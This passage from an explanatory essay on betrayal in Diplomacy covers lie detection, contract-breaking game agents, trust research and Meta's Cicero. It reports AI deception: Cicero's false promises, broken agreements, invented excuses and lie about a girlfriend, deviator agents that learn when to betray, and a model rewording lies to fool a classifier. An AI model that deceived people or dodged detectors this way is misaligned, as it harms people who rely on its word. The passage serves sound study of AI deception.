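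Wongkamjan and colleagues then tried the method on messages from a much larger collection of games with both human players and Cicero. Nobody had labelled the lies, so reviewers compared the promises in flagged messages with the orders that followed. The method flagged 1.4% of messages, and the reviewers judged 73% of those flags correct. The 73% figure is probably a better guide than the 95% figure to how the method would perform among unfamiliar players, though the reviewers could recognise only lies that showed up in the orders.

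Of the 61 lies the software missed in the first test, 41, such as false declarations of loyalty, contained no proposal that it could express as orders. In the other 20, the software had misread the proposal, and correcting those errors by hand raised recall from 24% to 30%. When the researchers tested only messages that explicitly proposed moves, recall was 41% and precision 87%.

### Wording and incentives

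A player's tone might show that something has changed in the player's mind, but not what the player would gain by attacking. Bait, switch and edge show when a lie would be profitable and dangerous, but for a given proposal and position, they are the same whether or not the ally is honest.

The results fit this. Neither wording nor incentives worked well alone, while the method that combined them made far fewer false accusations. Wongkamjan and colleagues didn't report how well the same classifier would do with wording alone, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa changed the results considerably, which suggests that wording matters a lot.

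A player can use both kinds of evidence without any software. Suppose France asks England to send its last fleet away from London. England should first ask what it would lose if France attacked, then whether France's messages have changed recently. An unusually warm letter matters little if England's coast is safe, and a dangerous request is less worrying if France had the same chance to attack last year and didn't.

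### Whether newer language models detect lies better

Llama 3.1-8B was a small model even for its time, so its failure is weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do with a Diplomacy board. The recent results come from other settings, and they don't suggest that detecting lies from text alone has become easy.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave language models different psychological theories of lying and had them judge whether statements from several datasets were true. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, and it varied little by theory, from 50.9% to 58.8%. The share of statements judged true varied much more: it was 32% with one theory and 88% with truth-default theory. Changing the theory could therefore make a model label many more statements as lies without making it much better at detecting lies.

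One model in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) labeled nearly every text truthful, the opposite of Llama's fault, so it caught at most 19% of the deceptive ones. It was right between 50% and 58% of the time, depending on the data and instructions.

Among recent tests, *Words or Deeds?* (2026) comes closest to an alliance. In it, 42 people played a repeated game resembling a prisoner's dilemma against AI agents and could talk with the agent before each decision. Eight language models then predicted the people's choices in 1,260 rounds. Using only the record of earlier decisions, the models separated cooperation from defection fairly well. For a random pair of rounds, one of each kind, they would rate cooperation as more likely in the round where the person cooperated about 80% of the time.

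Adding the conversations made the models believe what people said they would do.

| Rounds in which the person stated an intention | Accuracy from past decisions alone | Accuracy with the conversation added |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 74% |
| The person did as stated | 76% | 95% |
| The person did something else | 65% | 17% |

The overall accuracy is misleading. These figures imply that people kept to about 73% of their statements, so a model that believed every statement would be right most of the time but wrong in nearly every round with a false promise, which is when a warning would be useful. *Words or Deeds?* recommends weighing people's statements by their earlier decisions. That should help against habitual promise-breakers, but not against an ally who breaks a promise for the first time.

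Lies written by language models may show different signs. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses cues in messages that models wrote while playing Werewolf, a game in which some players must hide that they are werewolves. It warns against using the results as a lie detector, because a model playing a deceptive role in a game differs from someone lying in real life. The same caution applies to Diplomacy, where everyone has agreed to a game that allows lying.

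### Why a reliable sign would stop working

Niculae and colleagues did not expect anyone to detect betrayal with high accuracy. If players had a reliable way to avoid it, they would use it, and few betrayals would happen.

A warning sign of betrayal can stay reliable only if betrayers don't know about it, can't control it, or would lose too much by hiding it. Suppose every Diplomacy player learned that allies become unusually cheerful just before they attack. Players who received a cheerful letter would bring their armies home, so anyone planning an attack would write as usual. Loyal players would also have a reason to sound less friendly, to avoid alarming their allies. Cheerfulness would soon stop predicting attacks.

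People can control their wording fairly easily, and software makes it easier. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a language model could reword deceptive statements so that a classifier labeled them truthful.

A dishonest player has more trouble hiding its incentives than changing its tone. France can word its request however it likes, but London will still be undefended if England sends away its last fleet. To make the request look safer, France has to ask for something that exposes England less, which usually reduces what France could gain from a betrayal. So checking incentives can limit the damage from lies it fails to expose, even if everyone knows about the test.

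This protection is incomplete because the full method also uses the message's wording, which a sender could adjust, and depends on Cicero's evaluation of the position, which may be wrong. Wongkamjan and colleagues also warn that future AI systems might use their work to hide deception better.

### When a false alarm ends a good alliance

A detector can also do harm by flagging a loyal ally as a traitor. In the earlier example of striking first, England should stay loyal if the chance of a French attack is at most 20%. Suppose England has a detector that is right 57% of the time, whether or not France is planning to attack.

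| England's estimate before the warning | Estimate after the warning | England's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19% | Stay loyal |
| 18% | 23% | Attack first |

At 15%, the warning should make no difference. At 18%, it is just enough to make England attack, although France would have stayed loyal in 77 of every 100 such cases. England gains only about 0.1 points on average by attacking, while a loyal France loses 12 points if attacked. The player who reads the detector bears almost none of the loss from a false alarm, so England could find such warnings useful even if they left the two allies much worse off overall.

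A warning that was right 73% of the time would be much stronger evidence, but Wongkamjan and colleagues' method gives warnings about single messages. A player might lie about plans for one army, or about a conversation with Turkey, without intending to attack England.

The first test produced one false alarm. Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia would promise to use its Baltic fleet to defend Sweden against England. Germany could have made a short-term gain by breaking its promise, but kept it. A test based on temptation will tend to flag allies like this as likely traitors, even though giving up a gain to keep a promise is good evidence of loyalty. If Russia had attacked because of the warning, it would never have seen that evidence.

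People may also ignore correct warnings. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* describes this problem in its title. If a detector often accused honest allies, players would have more reason to dismiss its warnings, even the correct ones.

The harm depends on how a player responds to the warning. Wongkamjan and colleagues want warnings to make users question a suspicious proposal before accepting it, which they call "friction", but they have not yet tested this in live games. For example, England could ask France why the fleet has to leave London, or propose that both sides withdraw a unit.

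England could also keep an army at home. Suppose this lowers England's score by half a point if France is loyal, but leaves England with 4 points instead of 0 if France attacks. Keeping the army home is then better than trusting France once the chance of an attack is above about 11%, whereas striking first requires a 20% chance. A player can reasonably take a small precaution on evidence too weak to justify a war, provided that the ally doesn't mistake the precaution for preparation to attack.

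## What a betrayer pays in retaliation and lost reputation

Betraying an ally can hurt a player in three ways. The victim may retaliate, other players may refuse to make agreements with the betrayer for the rest of the game, and people who remember the betrayal may distrust the betrayer in later games. The more these reactions would hurt the betrayer, the larger the immediate gain must be to make the betrayal worthwhile.

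| Cost | When the betrayer escapes it |
|---|---|
| The victim retaliates | The attack leaves the victim too weak to fight back, or the game is about to end |
| Other players refuse to deal | They gain from the victim's losses, or never learn of the broken promise |
| The betrayer has a bad name in later games | Players hide or change their names, or never meet again |

If France captures most of England's home centres, England may have only a unit or two left to retaliate with. Germany may be glad to see England fall and offer France an alliance before the next turn. On a website where players know each other only as "France" or "Germany", nobody in the next game can tell who betrayed England in this one.

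### Diplomacy agents that sign contracts

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind measured the effect of retaliation. They started with programs that had learned the game by imitating human players and then improved through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards success. These programs could not communicate, so the researchers gave them a way to agree on contracts for the coming turn.

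They tested two kinds of contract:

- **Peace.** Each player promises not to move into provinces the other occupies, not to enter the other's supply centres, and not to help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.
- **Joint plan.** Each player promises an exact order for every unit. An agent can propose one plan to each of the other players, then chooses a single plan from all those it has sent or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same plan.

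An agent judges a contract by simulating the next turn many times and using a neural network to estimate each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. It proposes peace if its own chance is higher with the contract than without. For joint plans, it looks for the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. A plan that raises both players' chances by 3 points scores 9, while a plan that gives one player 5 points and the other 1 scores 5. The rule therefore favours deals that the other side is likely to accept.

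In the first tests, agents could not break their contracts. Agents that could negotiate joint plans won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and those that could negotiate peace contracts won up to 56% more often.

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. A "simple deviator" signs a contract and then chooses its orders as if the contract didn't exist. A "conditional deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract, works out its own best orders on that assumption, and breaks the contract whenever doing so looks even slightly better. Against agents that always kept their contracts and never reacted to a breach, conditional deviators won two to three times as often.

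### What changes when victims react

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of defender. Both negotiate normally until another player breaks a contract with them. One kind then refuses all deals with that player for the rest of the game. The other imposes sanctions, meaning that it acts to make the offender worse off even at some cost to itself. It chooses the orders with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning.

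The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to punishing the offender relative to its own success. When α is 0, the agent ignores the offence, and when α is very high, it tries only to make the offender lose. Kramár and colleagues used 1, which gives both aims equal weight. The figures below are an invented example.

| Orders | Own chance | Offender's chance | Other five players together | Score |
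|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the victim | 20% | 25% | 55% | −5 |
| Punish the offender | 18% | 15% | 67% | 3 |

An ordinary agent would choose the first set of orders and a punishing agent the second.

Both kinds of reaction worked, and punishment worked better. Each comparison with conditional deviators covered 10,000 games for each mix of players.

| What agents do after a breach | How conditional deviators fare against them |
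|---|---|
| Nothing | Win two to three times as often |
| Refuse further deals | Lose most of their advantage, and in some mixes win less often |
| Punish the offender | Win much less often, provided that punishers outnumber deviators |

The defenders react only when another player breaks a contract with them. They cannot warn each other, so a deviator could cheat each of the six other players once before running out of partners. Conditional deviators still did badly because they broke contracts for tiny gains and so made many enemies early in the game. In a game between people, the victim can also tell everyone else what happened. The experiment leaves out the harm this does to the betrayer. It also leaves out any damage to reputation in later games, because the agents start each game with no memory of the last.

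### A deviator that learned when to break its word

A more patient deviator might do better, so Kramár and colleagues built one that behaves honestly until the immediate gain from breaking a contract is above one limit and the danger from other players is below another. They tried many pairs of limits, each in over 40,000 games against six punishers, to find the pair that won most often.

The measure of danger compares two chances of winning after the breach. The first is the chance of the strongest player with whom the deviator has a contract, and the second is the combined chance of everyone else except the deviator. The danger is the smaller of the two. These examples are also invented.

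| Position after the breach | Deviator | Strongest partner | Everyone else | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is weak | 60% | 10% | 30% | 10 |
| Only the partner can still stop the deviator | 45% | 50% | 5% | 5 |
| The partner and others are all strong | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30 |

In the second row, breaking a contract changes little about how the partner will play, even though the partner is very strong. Only two players can realistically win there, so each already gains by holding the other back.

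The best version of this learned deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its joint plans. It broke the rest late in the game, on average in turn 82 of 101 for peace contracts and turn 93 of 110 for joint plans. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke its word, while an equal share among seven players would be 14%. The breach may not have caused most of these wins, because the deviator waited until its rivals were already weak.

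Over all games, the betrayer won only 1.7% more often than a punisher when players could agree on peace contracts, and 1.0% more often when they could agree on joint plans. If every game has one winner, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.25% for the punisher. Even in 40,000 games, chance can shift such a comparison by two or three per cent, so the advantage may be partly luck.

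The 99.8% figure is less reassuring for an ally than it sounds, because the deviator waited to betray until it could make a large gain at little risk, like the hostile player in Sobel's model. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes use the same strategy, and suggest that Diplomacy's design may explain why both people and programs use it.

### Who pays for punishment

In the invented example of the punisher's choice, the victim gives up 2 points of its chance of winning to take 10 from the offender. The other five players gain those 12 points between them. Each of them benefits if somebody punishes the offender, but would prefer that somebody else do it.

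Punishers play like ordinary negotiators as long as everyone keeps their contracts, so threatening punishment doesn't hurt their results while the threat works. Their results suffer when players break contracts anyway, and suffer more as the number of offenders rises. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of punishers is therefore only close to stable, because a member could do slightly better by breaking an occasional contract, or by no longer punishing others when doing so hurts its own results. If enough members stop punishing, frequent betrayal becomes profitable again. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that repeated games between the same players, or a system for tracking reputations, may be needed to prevent this.

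The agents also punish because the researchers built them to, and they never consider making peace, as a human victim might. Suppose France has attacked England, left it with two centres, and then offered it a place in a three-way draw. England can score as many points as France by forgiving the attack, at least under draw-size scoring. France may have expected this when it attacked.

A victim can be dangerous because it is nearly beaten. England may be too small to retake London, but if it has no hope of a draw, it loses nothing by helping Germany take England's last centres to keep them from France. France could lose the game as a result.

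### What a bad name could cost in later games

The first tests by Kramár and colleagues, with binding contracts, give a rough idea of how much less often a player would win if nobody would deal with them. The gap between negotiating and silent agents was largest when six agents could negotiate and one could not. With joint plans, each negotiator won 2.49 times as often as the silent agent. Assuming every game has a winner, the silent agent won about 6% of games, compared with the 14% it would win if all seven agents won equally often. With peace contracts, it won about 10%.

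Suppose a betrayal raises a player's chance of winning the current game from 30% to 60%. If everyone then refuses to deal with that player in later games, and this lowers the player's chance of winning each one by 8 percentage points, it takes four games to cancel the gain. Players would seldom shut someone out so completely, particularly when they need help against a stronger enemy, so it would usually take longer. Reputation is therefore a weak deterrent in a tournament of two or three rounds.

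### Victims who keep cooperating

Retaliation and lost reputation hurt a betrayer only if victims change their behaviour once they know about the betrayal, and some language-model agents don't. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four agents play five rounds of a stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. Anyone who hunts a hare gets 3, and anyone who hunts the stag while another player hunts a hare gets nothing. Before choosing, each agent sent the others a single word.

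In some games, a simple program replaced one or two of the agents. It always sent "stag" and then hunted a hare. In another version, the program always promised to hunt the stag and broke the promise only half of the time. Computer scientists call a participant that may send false messages "Byzantine". The table shows how often the real agents hunted the stag over 20 games of each kind.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
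|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One liar, half of the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

The agents could see everyone's earlier words and choices, and their written reasoning shows that they noticed the false promise by the second round. Yet when one member of the group always lied, the others still hunted the stag half the time over the whole game, though this could never succeed.

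Models differed sharply around this average. After the first false promise, Mixtral hunted hares for the rest of the game in all 13 games where it could react, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in all 19. Qwen2.5 did so in only 2 of 15 and Llama 3.3 in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 earned 2.42 points a round on average, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 earned 0.45. In one game, a Qwen agent noted in the fifth round that another player had kept hunting hares, but it took the repeated friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted the stag again.

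These four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more careful. In a second group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up hunting the stag for good in all 17 of its games. GPT-4o did the same in all 13 of its games, though in 8 of them it had hunted hares from the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. But in groups of five and six players, GPT-4o more often kept returning to the stag, so its response to betrayal depends partly on the group it plays in.

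The game gives victims no way to punish. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so the constant liar's score doesn't depend on whether its victims trust it. That liar did badly compared with players in groups without a liar, who averaged 8 points a round. A liar who broke its promises half the time earned 2.64 points, slightly more than its victims' 2.37 but much less than 8. Agents that switch to hares are protecting themselves, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would give up points to punish a betrayer.

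The damage is also worse than it would be in many other games because the rules require all four agents to cooperate. The three honest agents cannot expel the liar and hunt without it, whereas a Diplomacy player can stop helping one ally and keep working with another.

### How far trust recovers

How long a betrayal hurts the betrayer depends on whether the victim will ever trust them again. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) compared people whose partner had only been selfish with people whose partner had also lied. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, thought they were playing several rounds with another person, but the researchers had fixed the partner's moves in advance.

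In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If the participant passed it, the money tripled to $18, and the partner chose how much to give back. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. After every round, participants learned what the partner had chosen, even if they had kept their money.

Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a written promise of $12, which the partner then broke. The others received no message. Before the third round, the partner promised to return $9 from then on, apologised for taking so much, did both or did neither.

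The lies worked at first, as participants passed the money in the first two rounds 66% of the time after receiving a promise and 45% of the time without one. The next table shows how often they passed it afterwards. The percentages for rounds 3 to 6 follow from the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report. The long-run percentages come from their statistical model, which extends the trend beyond the rounds people played.

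| Message before round 3 | No earlier lies: rounds 3–6 | No earlier lies: long run | After lies: rounds 3–6 | After lies: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 89% | 36% | 52% |
| Promise | 85% | 90% | 47% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 92% | 39% | 58% |
| Both | 79% | 86% | 50% | 73% |

Fair conduct alone was enough to restore trust in a partner who had been selfish without lying, but it restored much less trust after lies. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers. The evidence for "never" is limited because it is extrapolated from four rounds. The estimated long-run gap is 37 percentage points (89% versus 52%), but the true gap could be anything from a few points to about 70.

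A promise mainly led participants to pass the money sooner. In the third round, it raised the share who passed by 58 percentage points if the partner hadn't lied before, but by only about 7 if the partner had. By the sixth round, it made no significant difference in either case, since participants could judge by the partner's conduct instead. The promise covered every round "including the last one", yet participants passed less often once they were told they had reached the last round.

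The apology had no significant effect on its own, but it only expressed regret. One that also offered an explanation or compensation might have worked better. Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post-violation trust*, also used a trust game and found that the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it.

Lying earned more in the short run. Among participants who received no message before the third round, a lying partner would have earned $12.92 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.30 for one who was only selfish. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.31 a round and the selfish partner $5.20. The liar was still $1.68 ahead after six rounds, but would lose that lead in the seventh if both kept earning what they had in the last four. A player who expects to need an ally for only a few more seasons may therefore gain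 by lying.

Trust is probably harder to repair in Diplomacy than in the experiment, where participants could watch their partner behave well without risking anything. An English player who refuses to deal with France never learns whether France would have kept the next promise. A French player who has taken London has an extra unit with which to attack again, while the money lost in the experiment did not make the partner more dangerous. Schweitzer and colleagues also expected betrayal to do more harm in an established relationship than it did between their anonymous strangers.

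### How often states honour alliances in war

Governments can't easily hide their identities, and they deal with each other for generations, so reputation should matter more to them than to most players. Even so, they break many of their promises to fight for each other, though researchers disagree about how many.

| Research | Commitments honoured | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies | About 25% | Whether allies joined a partner's war |
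| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | About 75% | Wars in which the treaty's own terms required action |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 50% | Updated records from 1816 to 2003 |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About two thirds | Updated records for two centuries, under several counting rules |

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, argued that the earlier figure was too low because it didn't account for the treaties' terms. Many treaties apply only to particular enemies or circumstances. A state that promised help only against Russia breaks no promise by staying out of its ally's war with France. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, again found that states kept their commitments about 75% of the time.

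*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) updated those records and extended them to 2003. Its figure is lower partly because of the added years, since it found a sharp difference between earlier and later wars. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) also found that alliances had been less reliable since the Second World War, especially those with more than two members. But a few closely related cases account for much of that decline, so it may be weak evidence about modern alliances in general.

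Measured reliability also depends on what researchers count. If one member of a ten-state alliance goes to war and only three of the other nine help, a researcher can record one broken alliance, or three allies who kept their word and six who did not. Storm (2023) reviews such problems for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment in *Measuring alliance reliability*. One is that researchers usually look for allies who joined the fighting, so they may miss those who helped in other ways.

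War is also a biased test of alliances. Aggressors often leave a country alone if they expect its allies to fight, so doubtful alliances are more likely to be tested than firm ones. Imagine 100 alliances, of which 80 are certain to hold and 20 would hold only one time in five. If aggressors test 4 of the firm alliances and 10 of the doubtful ones, the members will honour about 6 of those 14, or 43%, even though 84 of the original 100 would have held if all had been tested. Nieman and Gibler similarly argue that democracies look like reliable allies partly because they tend to be in peaceful regions where nobody tests their commitments.

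For these reasons, none of the percentages is the chance that a typical ally will keep its word. They also measure something milder than betrayal in Diplomacy, because a state can break a treaty by staying out of a war, without attacking its ally.

### Whether unreliable states find new allies

*Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi et al., 2012) studied alliances from 1816 to 2000 and found that a reputation for keeping agreements significantly raised a state's chance of joining later ones. This is some evidence that breaking an alliance makes it harder to find allies later, although reliable states may also attract partners for other reasons, such as stable governments.

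Unreliable states still find some allies. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, try to explain why other states sign treaties with them. An unreliable ally may fail to join a war, and a state that has cut its own military spending because it expected help could end up weaker than if it had never had an ally.

Betrayal may also affect the terms of a betrayer's later alliances. Leppo's dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, finds that a state's record affects how prospective allies negotiate with it, including how precisely they define each side's duties and how closely they tie their armed forces together. Similarly, a Diplomacy player can require a known betrayer to move first or leave a border open before agreeing to an alliance.

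## Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy with people

In 2022, researchers at Meta entered Cicero in an online Diplomacy league, where it negotiated in English with people who didn't know one of the players was an AI. Earlier Diplomacy programs either could not communicate or, like the agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, exchanged offers in a fixed format. Cicero was the first full test of an AI as an ally among human players, who had to judge its promises as they would any other player's.

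The results are now four years old. Unlike most later AI players, in which a language model chooses the moves, Cicero used a separate planning program to choose them and a language model to put the plans into words.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Bakhtin and colleagues had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of these included conversations, with nearly 13 million messages in all. The researchers trained one model to write messages like a Diplomacy player and another, the imitation model, to predict what people would order, given the board and the conversation. During each negotiation period, Cicero went through four steps:

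1. It predicted what each player would do.
2. It looked for its own best orders against those predictions.
3. Its language model wrote possible messages to match the orders planned for Cicero and for the player receiving the message.
4. A series of filters rejected bad messages.

Cicero updated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version.

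The first step needed more than imitation, because the imitation model was easy to fool. In one position, it gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement.

Cicero therefore also considered what each player stood to gain. In simplified form, the predicted chance that a player will choose a set of orders is proportional to

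(chance according to the imitation model) × e^(expected score / λ).

The number λ sets how closely the player follows human habits and the conversation. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of withdrawing and a 20% chance of attacking. If attacking would raise England's expected score by 10 percentage points (0.1), the prediction depends on λ as follows.

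| λ | Predicted chance of an English attack |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.03 | 88% |

Cicero used a range of values for λ to allow for both players who keep their word and players who do whatever benefits them most. In effect, it estimated whether the sender of a message would gain by breaking the promise in it, and never classified the message itself as a lie.

When Cicero chose its own orders, it gave the conversation much less weight. It picked the orders with the highest value of

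expected score + 0.003 × ln(chance according to the imitation model).

Suppose a human player in Cicero's position, after the same conversation, would be ten times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. The penalty to Cicero for breaking it is then 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of expected score, compared with an average player's score of about 14%. Cicero therefore tended to keep its promises when the alternatives were about equally good, but a fairly small gain was enough to change its orders.

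To make the messages match the plan, Bakhtin and colleagues labelled each human message in the training data with the orders it seemed to promise or propose. They did not use the orders players went on to give, because examples of players promising peace and then attacking would have taught the language model to promise peace when the plan was to attack. For the same reason, before training the labelling model, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. They found these turns by estimating how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be afterwards.

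Sixteen of the filters checked for nonsense, such as a reference to the wrong province. Another rejected messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, and in a small test it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A further filter estimated how each message would affect the recipient's moves. When the choice of message made enough difference, it dropped the three messages out of eight that were worst for Cicero. An honest warning of an attack would often be among them, because it would help the victim defend.

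### How Cicero could break a sincere promise

In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, Cicero plays France and is fighting England. It suggests ending the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Its next plan depends on the reply:

- If England agrees, and asks France to pull its fleet back to the North Atlantic, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that the English fleet will leave the English Channel. It plans to withdraw its own fleet and start moving its armies away from the coast.
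- If England refuses and says it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an English attack with about 90% confidence. It plans to attack Edinburgh and keep its armies on the coast.
- If England agrees but asks France to empty Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because the full request would leave it too exposed.

Suppose England agrees, Cicero promises to withdraw, and Germany then offers to support a French attack on England. The scores below are invented.

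| | Expected score if France withdraws | Expected score if France attacks | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Cicero promises to withdraw | 20% | 18% | Withdraw |
| After Germany's offer | 20% | 25% | Attack |

Cicero's promise was honest when sent, because it matched the plan at the time. Germany's offer then made attacking 5 points better, which outweighed the penalty of about 0.7 points for acting out of line with the conversation. Nothing in the design required Cicero to tell England that the plan had changed. The English player, unaware of the change, moved the fleet away as agreed and lost a province to an ally.

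A player who lies knows the promise is false when making it, while a player who changes plans meant it at the time. England can't tell from the orders which of these happened, and the loss is the same. An ally who sincerely promises peace but reconsiders after every message may be no safer than a liar. The difference matters mainly if England asks again just before the deadline. A liar can repeat the promise, but a player whose messages must match the current plan has to admit the change, avoid the question or stop replying.

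Cicero also took little account of the later consequences of breaking a promise. It planned its conversations only around the current turn and did not model how they might affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game. It estimated future scores using a model whose inputs included the board and recent orders but no messages. That model could learn that an attack tends to start a war, but not that the war is worse when the attacker had promised the victim peace.

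### Results in the 2022 league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It came second among the 19 players who completed at least five games, and was in the top 10% of those who played more than one. It ranked tenth of all 83 players by average score, but six of the nine above it had played only one game. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

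Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect this time pressure made Cicero's mistakes less noticeable. Longer negotiations would probably have been harder for Cicero. The games also stopped after eight game years, and points were proportional to the square of the number of centres each player held, so a player with 12 centres scored four times as much as one with 6. Both the known ending and the scoring favoured late attacks on allies.

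The website told users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the players that Cicero was in their games until the research was over. In an earlier experiment without messages, some people had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone had noticed Cicero was an AI. The results therefore show how Cicero did when people took it for a person, but show little about how far people would trust an ally they knew was an AI.

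### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to, and Meta AI's website presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* went further, reporting that the creators had deliberately removed Cicero's ability to lie. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a more careful claim from Mike Lewis, one of the creators, who said that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched its current plans, but that it sometimes "changes its mind".

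In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that Meta's claims were untrue. They said Cicero had planned deception in advance, broken agreements and told outright lies.

The evidence for planned deception comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it had already agreed to the attack when it reassured England.

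The order of the messages is good evidence that the promise was false from the start, but weaker evidence of a plan to deceive. Cicero's planner chose orders for units and had no way to represent a plan such as reassuring England first and attacking later. Meta improved the planner by having it play against itself without messages, so it could not have learned by trial and error that false promises win games.

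But a false promise could get through in other ways. The planner chose orders only for the current turn. For later turns, Cicero used a prediction of what a human player would do, so a promise about next season did not depend on any plan of its own. The language model also sometimes wrote messages that didn't match the plan it was given. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with the plan. And if one possible message reassured England while another revealed the attack, the filter would tend to reject the second.

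Park and colleagues define deception as systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the AI has intentions. Cicero fits this definition because it rejects messages based on how they would affect the recipient's moves. Park and colleagues also call the deception "premeditated", which can't be established from the transcripts. Testing that would require comparing each message with Cicero's plan at the time.

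The charge of breaking agreements is easier to settle. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of units and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Its design would lead one to expect this, since such agreements cover many turns and Cicero made a new plan after every message. *We Need to Talk About Cicero* similarly argues that Meta's specification had many gaps, partly because it was unclear how long Cicero's actions had to match its words. Lewis had already acknowledged that Cicero changed its plans. He judged its honesty when it sent a message, whereas Park and colleagues also judged it when the orders were revealed.

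When the Russian player asked for a reason, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first, a familiar motive among human players. The reply is poor evidence of why Cicero attacked, because the language model received planned orders without the reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that they had little control over its explanations.

Cicero told the outright lie after a ten-minute technical failure. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The lie was not part of a plan. People often mention their private lives during games, and the language model had learned to do the same, although Meta tried to prevent this by blocking about a hundred words and phrases. Park and colleagues suggest that the remark may have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem human. If so, it reinforced the false impression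 that Cicero was a person, which Meta had chosen not to correct.

Meta's researchers defended Cicero in a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, before Park and colleagues published their criticism. Posting as MetaAI_Official, they wrote that Cicero might change its mind and not follow through on what it had discussed, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. They added that the best human players seldom lie.

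Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, told Dharna, Lu and colleagues for *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans, but stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them. He said that it generated honest messages, but the filter rejected them all as harmful to its position. The filter in the published design is milder and always leaves five out of eight messages, so other filters may have contributed to the silence.

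Zijlstra also described how Cicero tried to keep working with an ally after making a move the ally would dislike. It would often begin the next turn by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time, and say that it would otherwise have changed its orders. The ally often accepted this as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero did not use the excuse repeatedly. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned the excuse from human players.

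This excuse is stronger evidence against Meta's description than the remark about the girlfriend, because it was false, recurred across games and helped Cicero keep allies it had let down. The rule that messages must match plans covered only part of what Cicero said.

| What Cicero wrote about | What the message had to match | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Its orders this turn | The plan at that moment | The plan changed afterwards, or the message did not fit it |
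| Its orders in later turns | A prediction of what a human player would do | Cicero had no commitment to act that way |
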